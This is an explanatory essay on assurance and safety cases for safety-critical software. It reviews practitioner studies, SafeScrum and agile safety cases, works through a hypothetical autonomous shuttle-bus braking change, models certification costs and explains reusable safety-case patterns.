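People who work with safety cases tend to like them. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine people with between six and 25 years' experience, including two software developers, two safety analysts and two assessors from a US federal agency. The interviewees then rated the importance of each benefit from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important):

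| Benefit | Interviewees who mentioned it | Average importance |
|---|---|---|
| Helps developers and assessors communicate | 7 | 3.86 |
| Makes the team think more rigorously about safety | 3 | 3.86 |
| Fills the gap where no rules exist yet for a new system | 2 | 3.71 |
| The diagrams are easy to engage with | 4 | 3.14 |

(These averages are possible with seven answers but not with nine, so it looks as if two people didn't rate the benefits.)

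The second benefit is the most relevant to safety. One analyst described writing down an argument, realising that part of it was an assumption, and asking, "But do we have evidence that it is true?" This is how the shuttle's engineer noticed the parked van. Both software developers mentioned this benefit, which is mildly encouraging because safety cases supposedly distract developers from their work.

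The interviewees also described seven difficulties, and rated all of them above 3 on average. The worst was navigating a large case, followed by keeping the case up to date when the software changes. Creating a convincing argument takes special skills and considerable experience, which adds to the cost.

The ratings are limited evidence. Cheng and colleagues invited 45 people, mostly personal contacts and people who attended software safety events, and only nine took part. Those nine may be keener on assurance cases than the rest. The ratings also measure how important respondents think a benefit is, not how often it occurs or what it is worth. A respondent could rate clear communication as extremely important and still think a short memo would achieve it at a far lower cost.

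Graydon and Holloway point out that surveys can reveal only what people know or think. Engineers know which gaps they found while writing a case, but not what they would have found by spending the same weeks on testing. People who have spent years learning a method also have an obvious motive to believe in it.

### Is there anything better since 2021?

Habli and colleagues called for a controlled comparison of projects with and without safety cases, but none seems to have appeared since. The hosts of the podcast The Safety of Work, discussing the Habli paper, suggest this is because researchers usually assume that safety cases work and look for ways to extend or automate them. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues still found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although they noted that practitioners mostly consider them effective.

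In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025), one of the York researchers, argues that changing the process of developing safety cases will do more good than inventing new notations and tools, and describes a process that makes authors look for ways in which the system may not be safe. This could well make safety cases more useful, but it doesn't measure whether they are worth their cost.

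The most concrete recent evidence comes from another set of interviews, reported in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024). The researchers interviewed 19 people from their own professional networks, with an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Twelve gave compliance as a reason for writing assurance cases, and twelve said they wanted to set out the argument in a structured way. Some gave both reasons, and one said they had started writing assurance cases only because a standard required it, but later came to think the work was much more important than that.

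The same person said their company had already written safety cases for several releases of its product when it began deliberately looking for reasons its arguments might be wrong. It found about 25 problems that nobody had seen before, and around 12 of them were not easy to fix.

This count measures something that matters, but it is not clear evidence for safety cases. The company's existing safety cases had missed all 25 problems, so the problems were found mainly because of the decision to attack the argument, though having an explicit argument presumably made that easier. The figures come from one person's memory, and a fresh look using some other method might have found many of the same problems. To put a value on the exercise, one would also need to know how many hours it took, how likely each problem was to hurt someone, and whether ordinary testing would have caught it first.

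## How does an agile safety case work?

Leaving the safety case until the end of a project can hold up approval of the finished product. *SafeScrum*, a short history by SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute behind much of the work in this area, mentions manufacturers that issued their safety cases up to six months after writing the last code. Companies often explain the delay by saying they need to know the system completely before they can write the case.

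Engineers build an agile safety case in small steps during development, adding claims and evidence as they become available and letting the assessor look at the current version at any time. Stålhane and Myklebust (2016) describe the method in a workshop paper, *The Agile Safety Case*, which they expanded into a book of the same title for railway signalling (Myklebust and Stålhane, 2018). The basic idea is older, since developers already had to keep updating their safety cases under the 1997 defence standard that required them for software. Stålhane and Myklebust tie the updates to Scrum's regular meetings and lists, so that updating the case becomes part of the team's routine.

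### What the team settles before the first sprint

Agile developers distrust large designs drawn up in advance, because requirements change. A safety case still needs some of that design, since nobody can list the ways a bus could hurt people without knowing roughly what it does, where it runs and what its main parts are.

The team therefore settles the architecture, meaning the main parts of the system and how they connect, before the first sprint and leaves the detailed design for later. *The Agile Safety Plan* (Myklebust, Stålhane and Lyngby, 2016) points out that architectural decisions are expensive to change. For the shuttle bus, one such decision might be to give the emergency stop its own wiring so it works even if the main computer crashes.

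Most of the risk analysis also comes before the first sprint. Engineers often start from the hazard logs of earlier projects, which list each hazard and what the company did about it. They can then go through an industry checklist, or ask what would happen if each of the system's functions failed. Engineers can use these methods early because they only need to know what the system does, not how the software does it. They have to leave fault trees and other methods that need design details until later.

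The analysis produces safety requirements, and the engineers assign each one to a part of the system. They also make a high-level plan for checking that the finished system meets the requirements.

All this goes into the agile safety plan. Myklebust and colleagues note how the safety plan contents required by the railway standard EN 50126 change for an agile project. For example, the team can expect to revise the scope several times, and it has to specify which checks it will do inside the sprints.

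The plan also lists the software tools the team will use. IEC 61508 sorts tools by the harm they could do. A text editor is harmless, a testing tool could fail to reveal a fault, and a compiler could introduce one. The team needs a certificate or other assurance for the testing tool and the compiler, and may have to change its plans if it can't get that assurance. Agile teams rerun their tests often, so an unreliable testing tool would undermine much of their evidence.

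Finally, the developer asks the assessor which documents they will want to see, and which information can stay in a database.

### The six parts of a railway safety case

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 doesn't mention safety cases, so Stålhane and Myklebust borrow their structure from EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling. It divides a safety case into six parts. The last column below follows from when the information exists:

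| Part | Contents | When the team can fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition of system | What the case covers, with version numbers | Draft before the first sprint; new version numbers as the system changes |
| 2. Quality management report | Evidence of how the company manages quality | Procedures before the first sprint; records of what people did in each sprint |
| 3. Safety management report | Evidence of how it manages safety | Plan and initial hazards before the first sprint; updates in each sprint |
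| 4. Technical safety report | Evidence that the system works safely, including when parts fail | Mostly during the sprints; final test results at the end |
| 5. Related safety cases | Cases for the components, and whether the system meets their conditions | As soon as the team chooses a component; check again after changes |
| 6. Conclusion | Summary of the evidence and the argument that the system is safe enough | After final validation |

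Most of the sprint work goes into Part 4. It has to cover correct operation, the effects of faults, outside influences such as heat or electrical interference, and the application conditions the operator must follow.

*Compliance with Regulations, AI, and Functional Safety Standards* (Myklebust, Stålhane and Vatn, 2025) also refers developers of high-risk AI systems to EN 50129 and the 2018 book for help with the quality management and technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires.

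For the argument itself, Stålhane and Myklebust prefer structured text to GSN diagrams, at least to begin with, because much of the industry is used to writing plain text. They adapt a format by Holloway of NASA, in which labels and numbering show how claims relate to each other. For the shuttle, part of it might look like this:

- Claim 2: The bus stops in time when somebody is in its path.
  - Context: Hazard log, version 14; speed limits for each stretch of the route.
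  - Strategy: Argue over each hazard in the log that involves braking.
  - Claim 2.1: On the open road, the bus stops within 7 metres from 18 km/h.
    - Evidence: Brake test report, version 3.
  - Claim 2.2: Beside the parked vans, the bus stops within 3.6 metres from 12 km/h.
    - Evidence: Brake test report, version 3; speed limiter test, version 2.

The text only refers to the evidence, so it stays short, and an engineer can update it by changing a line or two.

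### How SafeScrum adapts Scrum

SafeScrum, the version of Scrum that Stålhane and Myklebust use, grew out of a 2011 meeting between safety experts and an agile expert. In *The application of Safe Scrum to IEC 61508 certifiable software*, Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen (2012) checked whether a Scrum team would meet each of 372 sections and bullet points in the software part of IEC 61508. Even with an adapted version of Scrum, they found 15 issues that needed changes, including how to plan safety validation. Some experts on the standard's committee opposed agile development at first, but SINTEF reports that the committee had accepted it by 2015, and that certification bodies agreed to accept SafeScrum that year.

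The main adaptation is to use Scrum only for developing the software. In the 2012 version, hazard analysis of the whole system, the choice of safety integrity level and high-level planning stay outside the sprints. If a new safety requirement emerges during a sprint, people outside the sprint define it and add it to the backlog. In the 2016 paper, Stålhane and Myklebust loosen this separation. They want developers to join safety experts and customer representatives in the hazard analysis, partly to make the developers more aware of safety.

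During sprints, the team keeps its safety requirements in a separate backlog or tags them in a shared one. Safety requirements tend to be stable, while customers often change their minds about features. Cross-references show which features affect which safety requirements. For the shuttle, the feature "pull up smoothly at bus stops" would refer to the requirement on stopping distance, so a developer working on the feature can see that it affects safety.

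The team also records links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Developers typically write an automated test before the code, and independent testers have to write at least some of the tests.

The team then does extra safety work in Scrum's ordinary meetings. In sprint planning, it decides how to meet each safety requirement and puts a reference to the solution in the safety case. It also asks whether any new feature creates a new risk. If so, it analyses the risk during the sprint or sends the feature back for another hazard analysis.

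At Scrum's short daily meeting, people normally report what they did yesterday, what they plan to do today and any problems they face. Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane (2018), in *Agile practices when developing safety systems*, add a fourth question, whether the completed work affects safety. If somebody says yes, the meeting ends and the people with the relevant knowledge stay behind to resolve the issue. If they can't, they call in a safety expert, then the assessor. An "I'm not sure" also gets a follow-up, for example from the safety manager.

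After each sprint, the team holds a retrospective to discuss how the work went and to update the hazard log and the safety case. New hazards go into the log as soon as anyone finds them, but the evidence usually takes longer because somebody has to add the necessary tests to a later sprint.

The assessor doesn't normally attend every sprint review, the meeting where the team demonstrates its work. An independent safety validator may help check the results of each sprint, and the team contacts the assessor quickly if it finds a departure from the standard or isn't sure what the standard means. Early contact can also clear up simple misunderstandings. Myklebust and colleagues found that some assessors took "unit testing" to mean testing a whole function of the system, while most developers use it to mean testing a small piece of code.

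Companies usually finish the whole change impact analysis before they start on a change. This delays the work, and engineers often fail to foresee everything the change will affect. *Agile Change Impact Analysis of Safety Critical Software* (Stålhane, Hanssen and colleagues, 2014) therefore splits the analysis. The team does a short version before starting the change. It continues the analysis in sprint planning, when it knows more about the design, and in the sprint review, when the customer's representative may change the backlog.

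For a simple change, a developer analyzes it and records why it is simple. For any other change, the team traces which code it affects, checks that code for effects on safety, and decides whether to go ahead. The results go into a report that grows with the system. Stålhane and colleagues had not yet tried this process in industry when they published it, though they had started two pilot projects.

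### New braking software for the shuttle

Suppose standing passengers complain that the bus throws them forward when it stops, and the manufacturer decides to make it brake more gently. Suppose also that the operator has already replaced the parking ban with a 12 km/h limit beside the parked vans.

With the proposed software, the bus would brake at 2 m/s² instead of 2.5, and take 0.6 seconds to begin braking instead of 0.4. From 18 km/h, it would need 5 × 0.6 + 25/(2 × 2) = 9.25 metres to stop, still well under the 20 metres at which it detects a child. Beside the vans, where it travels at 12 km/h, it would need about 4.8 metres, but a child could step out only 4 metres ahead. An engineer who checked only Claim 2.1 might approve the change, but the links in the backlog also lead to Claim 2.2, which the change would make false.

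In sprint planning, before anyone writes code, the team changes the design so that the bus brakes gently at bus stops and as hard as before for obstacles. This creates a new hazard, because the software might choose gentle braking when a child is in the way. The team adds the hazard to the log and writes a safety story, which is a short requirement in a set form: "To keep obstacle braking safe, the system must avoid gentle braking when somebody is in the bus's path." The team puts the story in the safety backlog with a link to the analysis behind it, and an independent tester starts writing a test for it.

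A few days later, a developer mentions at the daily meeting that the software needs an extra 0.1 seconds to choose between the two kinds of braking, and isn't sure whether this affects safety. Three people stay behind to work it out. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the bus needs 7.5 metres to stop from 18 km/h, which is fine. From 12 km/h it needs 3.9 metres, so it would stop about 10 centimetres short of the child.

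They decide that this is too close and ask the operator to lower the limit beside the vans to 10 km/h, which reduces the stopping distance to about 2.9 metres. The new limit becomes a safety-related application condition, and the operator has to accept it.

The change has now reopened all four of the main claims in the safety case, though some of the old evidence still holds:

| Claim | Evidence to replace or add | Evidence that still holds |
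|---|---|---|
| The bus stays on its route and below the speed limit | Speed limiter tests, including the new 10 km/h stretch | Route survey |
| It detects people and vehicles and stops in time | Braking measurements; track tests of stopping; analysis of what happens if the software chooses the wrong kind of braking | Earlier measurements of detection distance; analysis of sensor faults |
| The safety driver can always take over and stop the bus | Takeover trials; tests that the emergency stop triggers hard braking | Training records |
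| The operator runs the bus only in the assumed conditions | Operating manual with the new limit; the operator's acceptance of it | Weather and maintenance logs |

The savings depend heavily on the last column. *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk* (Jaradat and Bate, 2016) notes that engineers who don't understand the effects of a change have to recheck more than necessary. GSN helps them follow the links from a changed item, but doesn't show whether the linked claims are still true.

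Jaradat and Bate suggest using contracts that each state a guarantee and the assumptions behind it. For the shuttle, the guarantee might be that hard braking begins within 0.5 seconds, assuming a particular brake controller and version of the braking software. If a later sprint changes only the door software, and the doors share nothing with the brakes, the assumptions still hold and nobody has to repeat the braking tests.

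At the end of the sprint, the assessor receives the updated impact report, which records why the team rejected gentle braking for obstacles, what new hazard the chosen design created and why the speed limit changed. In the safety case, Claim 2.2 now gives a stopping distance of 2.9 metres from 10 km/h and cites version 4 of the brake test report. The assessor can trace that claim to the requirement, the code and the test results. If the team can't use the test track until next month, the claim stays open and the assessor can see that it is open.

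The new software may still not go on the road straight away. SafeScrum teams often run several sprints before they combine the results into a testable system, and changes to the brakes may need approval. Myklebust and colleagues describe UN rules under which a manufacturer gives its approved software an identification number and updates the number when it modifies an approved system. The number helps people track which software each bus is running. To speed up security patches, they suggest letting the manufacturer install a patch without updating the safety case if an impact analysis finds no effect on safety.

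### Where the savings should come from

Stålhane and Myklebust admit that a safety case involves extra paperwork that doesn't benefit the customer. They expect the agile approach to make the whole process cheaper, though in 2016 they had found no empirical research on safety cases in agile projects.

One expected saving is less rework. The shuttle team found the problem beside the vans before writing any code, and found the extra 0.1 seconds while the developer was still working on the code. If the team had written the safety case a year later, other features might already have depended on the braking software and would have needed retesting too.

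However, evidence can go out of date several times during development. If five sprints change the brakes and each change needs two days of track tests, the team spends ten days on the track instead of the two needed for a single round of tests at the end. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but track tests need a bus, a driver and a dummy. The team could postpone the track tests until it combines the work of several sprints, but it might then find braking problems later.

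Approving a safety case in parallel with development mainly saves calendar time. If reviewing a complete case takes eight weeks, and the assessor has reviewed three quarters of it before the last sprint ends, the remaining review delays the product by two weeks instead of eight. The assessor may not work fewer hours, and could work more if the same claims keep changing. An assessor who helps solve a problem may also have to judge their own advice later. Myklebust and colleagues say that independent roles shouldn't work too closely with the other teams.

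Agreeing on documents in advance should reduce the writing, including unnecessary material people add just in case. For example, if the assessor agrees that test results can stay in the testing tool, nobody has to copy them into a report.

Stålhane and Myklebust also suggest agreeing on a list of acceptable evidence for each type of hazard. An engineer who found another braking hazard would then know that it needed a track test. They stress, however, that the list shouldn't replace thinking. This approach has less scope at higher safety integrity levels. EN 50129 recommends inspecting the documents that the industry and the authority have agreed on for levels 1 and 2, but all documents for levels 3 and 4.

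Final validation should also be smaller, because the team has already validated most of the system during the sprints. The team can concentrate on how the parts work together and on what has changed since the last tests. However, it can rely on the earlier results only if they still apply to the final version. If the last sprint changed the order in which the bus's computer runs its tasks, the braking delay might no longer be 0.5 seconds, and the team would have to repeat every test that depended on timing.

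### Choosing practices with AgileSafe

SafeScrum adapts one agile method to safety standards. *Introducing Agile Practices Into Development Processes of Safety Critical Software* (Łukasiewicz and Górski, 2018) presents AgileSafe, which instead helps a team choose from a collection of agile practices. AgileSafe uses argument templates to check that the chosen practices will produce the evidence a standard requires.

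The user names the standards that apply and rates the project on seven scales, including team size, where the members work and how complicated the subject is. AgileSafe compares these answers with a database of practices. Each entry lists the circumstances that suit the practice and the requirements it helps to meet. AgileSafe suggests every practice that suits the project and helps to meet at least one requirement. The user makes the final choice, since several suggestions may do the same job.

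Łukasiewicz and Górski use the example of GlucoMet, an insulin pump system that continuously monitors blood glucose and must comply with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Its 10 to 50 developers work in the same building for a fairly flexible organisation. The database's entry for SafeScrum's separate safety backlog covers teams of up to several hundred people and all but the most rigid organisations, so the practice would suit GlucoMet. According to the entry, the backlog also helps meet ISO 14971's requirement for risk evaluation, because the team can keep and evaluate the risks there.

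The argument templates follow the structure of the standard. A general template lists the practices that could provide evidence for each requirement, and any project under that standard can reuse it. The user then removes the practices the project won't follow. If this leaves a requirement without a supporting practice, the team can see the gap before development starts, when it is still easy to choose another practice. During development, the team attaches the actual evidence to a project-specific version of the argument.

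This addresses a real worry about agile methods, that a team will drop a document and later find out the assessor needed it. But the arguments only cover compliance with the standard. For example, a separate backlog gives the team somewhere to record its risks, but doesn't show that anyone evaluated them correctly. The advice also depends on the database, and whoever adds a practice has to judge which projects and requirements it suits.

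Łukasiewicz and Górski had tried parts of AgileSafe in student projects. Experts from Poland and Norway also evaluated it, along with two developers from a Norwegian company that makes safety-critical systems, and the results were positive. The database still needed more practices and more ready-made arguments for common standards before companies could easily use it.

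## Has the agile approach been shown to cost less?

Nobody seems to have shown yet that the agile approach costs less. To measure a saving, researchers would have to compare the hours spent on safety cases in similar projects, where some teams build the case in small steps and others write it at the end. The evidence consists of reports from the people who developed the method, a few trials in companies, and interviews. Most of it concerns whether an agile team can satisfy a safety standard at all.

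### What the method's developers report

Myklebust and colleagues have the most experience. In their paper on shuttle buses, they mention more than a hundred projects related to safety cases, mainly on railways. They say the agile approach made software developers and project engineers more aware of safety, more confident, and better at understanding the safety problems. They predict that a team that understands its system better will work more efficiently, which is plausible, but they don't give hours or costs for any of these projects.

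Myklebust and colleagues are also cautious about cost in their 2018 review of 50 agile practices, saying only that the practices may reduce costs and warning that automating acceptance tests takes a lot of work. *Software development cost related to different SILs in an agile development environment* (Myklebust, Stålhane and Haugset, 2015) examines how cost varies with the safety integrity level within agile development, not whether agile development is cheaper than conventional development.

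SINTEF registered SafeScrum as a trademark in 2015, and its researchers have published books about the method. Because they have a stake in its success, independent cost figures would be especially useful.

*Safety-Critical Systems and Agile Development* (Kasauli, Knauss and colleagues, 2018), a review of 34 papers published between 2001 and 2017, offers only limited evidence that agile methods cost less. Five of the papers list lower costs as a benefit, through simpler designs and less rework. At least three of those five have an author who helped create SafeScrum or AgileSafe, which makes their support less independent. The claims are also about software development in general, and a project could spend less on coding but just as much on its safety case.

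Nine of the 34 papers described the heavy demand for documentation as a challenge, and nine said the same about planning in advance. Kasauli and colleagues also noticed that the papers from 2006 to 2010 were very positive about agile methods, while later ones discussed more and more difficulties. That is probably to be expected as people moved from proposing the idea to trying it.

### Trials in companies

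An ordinary Scrum team has no separate person in charge of quality and checks its own work during sprints and in its regular meetings. In *Quality assurance in scrum applied to safety critical software* (2016), Hanssen and colleagues report that this was not enough in an industrial SafeScrum project that had to meet IEC 61508. They analysed the standard, consulted an independent assessor, and worked with the team to identify extra tasks for a new quality assurance role.

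This role takes hours that an ordinary Scrum team doesn't spend. That suggests a company can't budget for SafeScrum by adding a few weeks for writing the safety case to the cost of its usual Scrum projects. But a conventional project under IEC 61508 also has to do quality assurance, so the result doesn't show that SafeScrum is more expensive than conventional development.

SafeScrum defines twelve roles, which is itself a burden for a very small company. Van der Veen, in a master's thesis at the University of Twente, cut these to five: a Scrum master who runs the process, a product owner who sets priorities, a safety and reliability engineer, the development team, and an external assessor. A micro-sized company tried this version for two sprints on a low-risk project, and the results looked promising. However, the company had never developed safety-critical software, so it had no earlier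 project to compare the cost with.

Large companies have the opposite problem. Steghöfer, Knauss and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that SafeScrum assumes that one team controls the whole product, while several dozen teams may work on a car. They discussed this with three experts, two from car manufacturers and one from a medical device company. The experts described several ways in which money leaks away:

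- Companies often can't tell which changes affect safety, so they put more of them than necessary through an expensive formal approval process.
- When a component mixes safety-critical and ordinary functions, engineers tend to develop all of it to the stricter standard. If the shuttle's braking software shared a component with its passenger information screen, the company could end up paying for a very rigorously tested screen.
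- A central team often looks after the safety case, so other teams have to wait for it. Dividing the case into modules would let each team update its own part, but none of the three experts' companies used any of the published methods for doing this.

R-Scrum, the main alternative to SafeScrum, has even less evidence behind it. In *Scaling Agile Methods to Regulated Environments*, Fitzgerald, Stol and colleagues describe it as a set of practices that worked well at QUMAS, a company that makes compliance management software. Two of the paper's four authors worked for QUMAS. In 2019, Steghöfer and colleagues knew of no study that tested R-Scrum anywhere else.

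Heeager and Nielsen (2020), in *Meshing Agile and Plan-Driven Development in Safety-Critical Software*, studied a software team that used Scrum inside a much larger medical device project, which followed a conventional plan. They had no method of their own to promote. They asked how the team could combine the two approaches but did not ask which was cheaper, and they too noted how little empirical evidence exists.

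For an actual comparison of costs, one has to look beyond safety. Hira (2024) reproduces a set of estimates from MITRE, an American non-profit that advises the government, of how agile programmes compare with conventional ones:

| Type of cost | Best case for agile | Worst case for agile |
|---|---|---|
| Management and systems engineering | No change | Higher |
| Software development | Lower | No change |
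| Integration and testing | No change | Higher |
| Deployment | No change | Much higher |
| Training | Higher | Much higher |
| Sustainment (upkeep after delivery) | Much lower | Lower |

These are broad ranges for programmes in general, and Hira questions whether they are reliable. They are still a reason not to look at only one row. A manufacturer might well save on upkeep, as the table suggests, but lose those savings on deployment, especially if an assessor must approve every deployment.

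### Paying for every release

Diemert and colleagues report that Doss and Kelly surveyed 31 practitioners about agile development of safety-critical systems. The practitioners viewed it positively overall, and most recognised the importance of re-evaluating the assurance case regularly. But when Diemert and colleagues asked their own 19 interviewees why they prepared assurance cases, only six mentioned having a "live" model of the assurance. Many people may approve of up-to-date cases without having much reason to pay for them.

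*Challenges in Flexible Safety-Critical Software Development* (Holmén Notander, Höst and Runeson, 2013), an interview study from Lund University, suggests why. Its five interviewees were safety managers and architects at four companies, in robotics, railway signalling, industrial automation and aerospace. The safety manager at the automation company said that the cost of certification depended on the number of releases, not on the effort that went into them. Such a company saves money by grouping its changes into a few big releases, whereas agile methods recommend frequent small ones.

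Only one person said this, but it fits the minimum of 82 hours of documentation needed to recertify even a one-line fix. The same manager wanted a more agile process, but the certifier insisted on following the standard, which required each stage to be finished before the next began. By contrast, the aerospace company's project teams used Scrum, and its safety manager saw no conflict with the airliner software guidelines, which set objectives and let the company decide how to meet them.

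Certifiers have become more open to agile development since then, but certification still costs money. In *DevOps*, the same people develop and run the software, so they can release improvements quickly and learn from how customers use them. *When Continuous Delivery Is Not an Option* (2025) describes an industrial automation supplier that can adopt this approach only to a limited extent. Updating hardware, installing systems and certifying them is slow and expensive, which limits how often the company can deliver software. It therefore concentrates on automating its builds, integration and internal checks. It also learns less from its customers, because infrequent deliveries limit the data it can collect.

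The car and medical device experts who spoke to Steghöfer and colleagues wanted to be able to prove compliance at any moment, but they didn't know how large a change should trigger a new safety argument, or how to balance up-to-date arguments against the resources needed to produce them. How often to update the argument is still an open question, and the answer has a large effect on cost.

### When cheaper updates cost more

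Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer releases new software twice a year and spends 400 hours updating the safety case each time, or 2 × 400 = 800 hours a year. It then switches to an agile safety case and monthly releases. The yearly total falls to 12 × 60 = 720 hours if each update takes 60 hours, but rises to 12 × 80 = 960 hours if each takes 80.

In the second case, each update takes 80% less time than before, but the yearly total is 20% higher because there are six times as many releases. To save any time overall, the company would have to finish each update in less than a sixth of the original 400 hours, or about 67 hours. A company that reports only how much faster its updates have become could easily be spending more time on them each year.

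Whether an update can get that cheap depends on what the hours consist of. Some of the work comes with every release, however small, such as issuing new version numbers, checking that the documents agree and preparing a package for the assessor. Call this F hours. The rest depends on how much the software changes over the year, however the company divides it into releases. Call this V hours. With n releases a year, the total is

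nF + V.

If F was originally 40 and V was 720, the company spent 2 × 40 + 720 = 800 hours. Switching to monthly releases and changing nothing else would raise this to 12 × 40 + 720 = 1,200 hours. More frequent releases can only add hours in this model, so any savings have to come from reducing F or V.

Suppose the agile approach reduces V by a quarter, to 540 hours. If better tools also reduce F to 15 hours, the total is 12 × 15 + 540 = 720 hours. If F falls only to 35, the total is 12 × 35 + 540 = 960 hours. These are the same two totals as before, and the whole difference between them comes from routine work on each release. The break-even point is about 22 hours per release. A company that wants monthly releases should probably spend money on automating this work first.

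It could also build the safety case in small steps but keep releasing only twice a year. With V at 540 and F still at 40, it would need 2 × 40 + 540 = 620 hours, fewer than in any other example. Updating the case every two weeks would add some work, but the company would still save time overall if this took less than 180 hours a year, or about seven hours per sprint.

These figures are invented, and they leave out the benefits of frequent releases. A safety fix that is equally likely to be ready at any point in the year waits an average of three months for the next release when there are two a year, and about two weeks when there are twelve. An extra 160 hours of work could be worthwhile if it gets better obstacle detection onto the road two and a half months sooner.

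### What could use up the savings

Some changes are too fundamental to handle in small steps. Heeager and Nielsen note that new requirements can severely affect a system's architecture and may invalidate the safety argument. If the operator decided to run the shuttle after dark, for example, the shuttle might need different sensors, and the daylight track tests would no longer support the claim that it detects people in time. The team would have to redo most of that evidence whichever method it used.

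SafeScrum teams try to avoid this by settling the architecture before the first sprint, but Kasauli and colleagues report that agile teams struggle to judge how much advance planning is enough. A team that plans too little may have to rebuild the system later, but months of planning take away much of the flexibility it wanted.

A good architecture can also make later changes less expensive. The railway company in the Lund study built its software in layers, with general functions at the bottom and customer-specific ones at the top. It could change an upper layer without recertifying the lower ones. Changing a lower layer did affect those above it, and the company still had to certify each complete system. But a conventional project could use the same design, so a company that introduces layers and agile methods together shouldn't credit agile methods with all the savings.

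Assessors also charge for their time. Each time they review the case, they have to remind themselves how the system works, find out what has changed and write up their conclusions. If this takes five hours per release on top of the review itself, it adds 60 hours a year with twelve releases but only 10 with two. In the example where each update took 60 hours, the extra 50 hours would reduce the manufacturer's saving from 80 hours to 30.

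The usual reply, that the assessor needs to look only at what is new, is reasonable if the manufacturer has the links and version records to show that everything else is the same. The experts who spoke to Steghöfer and colleagues found consistent version records hard to produce when different teams keep their documents in different systems. The automation company's safety manager told Holmén Notander and colleagues that maintaining the links took a lot of work, and that the company probably wouldn't do it if the standard didn't require it.

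An assessor who visits every month may also get too close to the team. ISO/IEC 17021, the standard for organisations that certify companies' management systems, lists familiarity among the threats to impartiality, because an auditor who comes to trust people may stop asking them for evidence. An assessor who has spent a year discussing the shuttle's brakes with its developers, and has come to like the developers, might check the last set of test results less carefully.

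On the other hand, an assessor who sees the case only at the end is also under pressure, because rejecting it would delay a finished product. Rejecting it earlier is much easier. The company can also limit the risk by having the assessor judge whether evidence is adequate without suggesting designs, and by recording the assessor's advice. The aerospace company in the Lund study did something similar within its own teams. It kept track of who had done what, because nobody could both produce and review the same piece of work.

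A more thorough precaution is to bring in a second assessor, who has never met the team, for the final review. If that took 40 hours a year, the manufacturer's remaining saving of 30 hours would become a loss of 10.

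## How much of a safety case can be reused or generated?

A company that has written a safety case for one shuttle bus should be able to write the second one faster. How much faster depends on what it reuses:

| What the company reuses | What it saves | What somebody still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Document template: headings, standard text, tables to fill in | Deciding on the layout and agreeing it with the assessor | Everything specific to the bus |
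| Argument pattern: claims and reasoning with blanks | Working out how the argument should go | Whether the reasoning suits this bus, and the evidence for every claim |
| Module: a finished argument for one component, with its evidence | Most of the work on that component | Whether the bus meets the component's conditions, and how the component affects other parts |
| Evidence, such as an old test report | Repeating the test | Whether the test still matches the current version and its surroundings |

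Templates are the safest part of a safety case to reuse because they contain no claims about the bus, but they leave the most work to do. Reusing an old test report can save days of track testing, but its results may not apply to the new bus, and nothing in the report would show that.

### Sorting the 31 documents

Myklebust and colleagues went through the 31 software documents listed in IEC 61508 and judged how a company could produce each one:

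| Class | Documents | Examples | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable | 17 | Validation plan, architecture description, user instructions | Low |
| Generated by tools | 9 | Test reports, list of source code | High at first, then low |
| New | 4 | Safety validation report, change request, change impact analysis, change log | High |
| Combined with others | 1 | Code review report | Not given |

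(The counts come from the paper's detailed table. Its summary table has 16 reusable documents and five new ones, because it puts two documents in both groups and leaves out two others.)

A document counts as "reusable" here if large parts of it stay the same and somebody adapts the rest, in some cases every sprint. The functional safety assessment report is reusable in this sense, for example, but nobody can finish it until the last test results are in. So although 17 of the 31 documents (55%) are reusable, a company can't expect to avoid 55% of the work. The four new documents also include the two that take at least 40 hours each, the safety validation report and the change impact analysis. A company can't copy these from an earlier safety case because they record what is different about the current one.

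Myklebust and colleagues also suggest merging 12 of the documents into four, which would leave 23. This mostly avoids repeating introductions and cross-references. They think a dated photograph of a whiteboard, with a list of who was there, could be enough for some design records if the assessor agrees.

The five authors were well placed to judge, as they included an assessor, a safety expert and somebody from a company that regularly gets its software certified. But they describe their classifications as partly subjective, and they had not yet tried the approach in industry. The table is an informed opinion about what companies could reuse, and nobody measured any savings. They also warn that reuse works only if people write the documents with reuse in mind, which makes the first version more expensive.

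### How a pattern works

Engineers were copying arguments out of old safety cases long before anyone proposed patterns. Kelly and McDermid list several problems with this in *Safety Case Patterns*. The new system may not match the old one closely enough for the argument to hold. If somebody finds a mistake in the original, nobody knows where the copies are. The company also has no record of which arguments worked well or why, so it relies on people's memories.

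Safety engineers took the idea of reusable patterns from software designers, who had taken it from the architect Christopher Alexander. Alexander tried to write down what makes a courtyard pleasant, such as a way through, a view out and something to look at, so that other architects could use the principle without copying the courtyard.

A safety-case pattern similarly has a fixed structure, blanks to fill in, and a written description of when to use it and when not to. One of Kelly and McDermid's patterns argues that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Its fixed structure divides the hazards into three groups. The author has to show that no intolerable risks remain, that all tolerable risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that the other risks are negligible. For each tolerable hazard, which the pattern calls {Hazard X}, the author then has to support three claims:

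- {Hazard X} is unavoidable, because the thing that causes it has some benefit.
- The company has taken measures to reduce the risk.
- Reducing the risk further would be disproportionately expensive.

Curly brackets mark the blanks. The author also has to supply a list of hazards and define "intolerable", "tolerable", "negligible" and "disproportionate". In GSN, a small triangle under a box shows that the box still has blanks, and a number beside an arrow shows how many times to repeat what follows. A hazard log with 30 tolerable hazards produces 30 copies of the three claims.

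According to its description, the pattern is for places where people accept this principle as a way to decide how much safety is enough. The description also lists pitfalls. For instance, the three definitions might not cover every risk, or the company might not have agreed when to stop reducing risks, and spend far more on one hazard than on another that is equally serious.

Here is the pattern filled in for the hazard beside the parked vans, where the shuttle now has a 10 km/h limit:

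| Part of the pattern | Filled in for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| {Hazard X} | The bus hits somebody who steps out from behind a parked van |
| Definition of "tolerable" | Risk category B or C in the operator's hazard log |
| Why the hazard is unavoidable | The only road to the campus goes past the vans |
| Measures taken | 10 km/h limit; the bus stops within 2.9 metres, and a child could step out no closer than 4 metres ahead (brake test report, version 4) |
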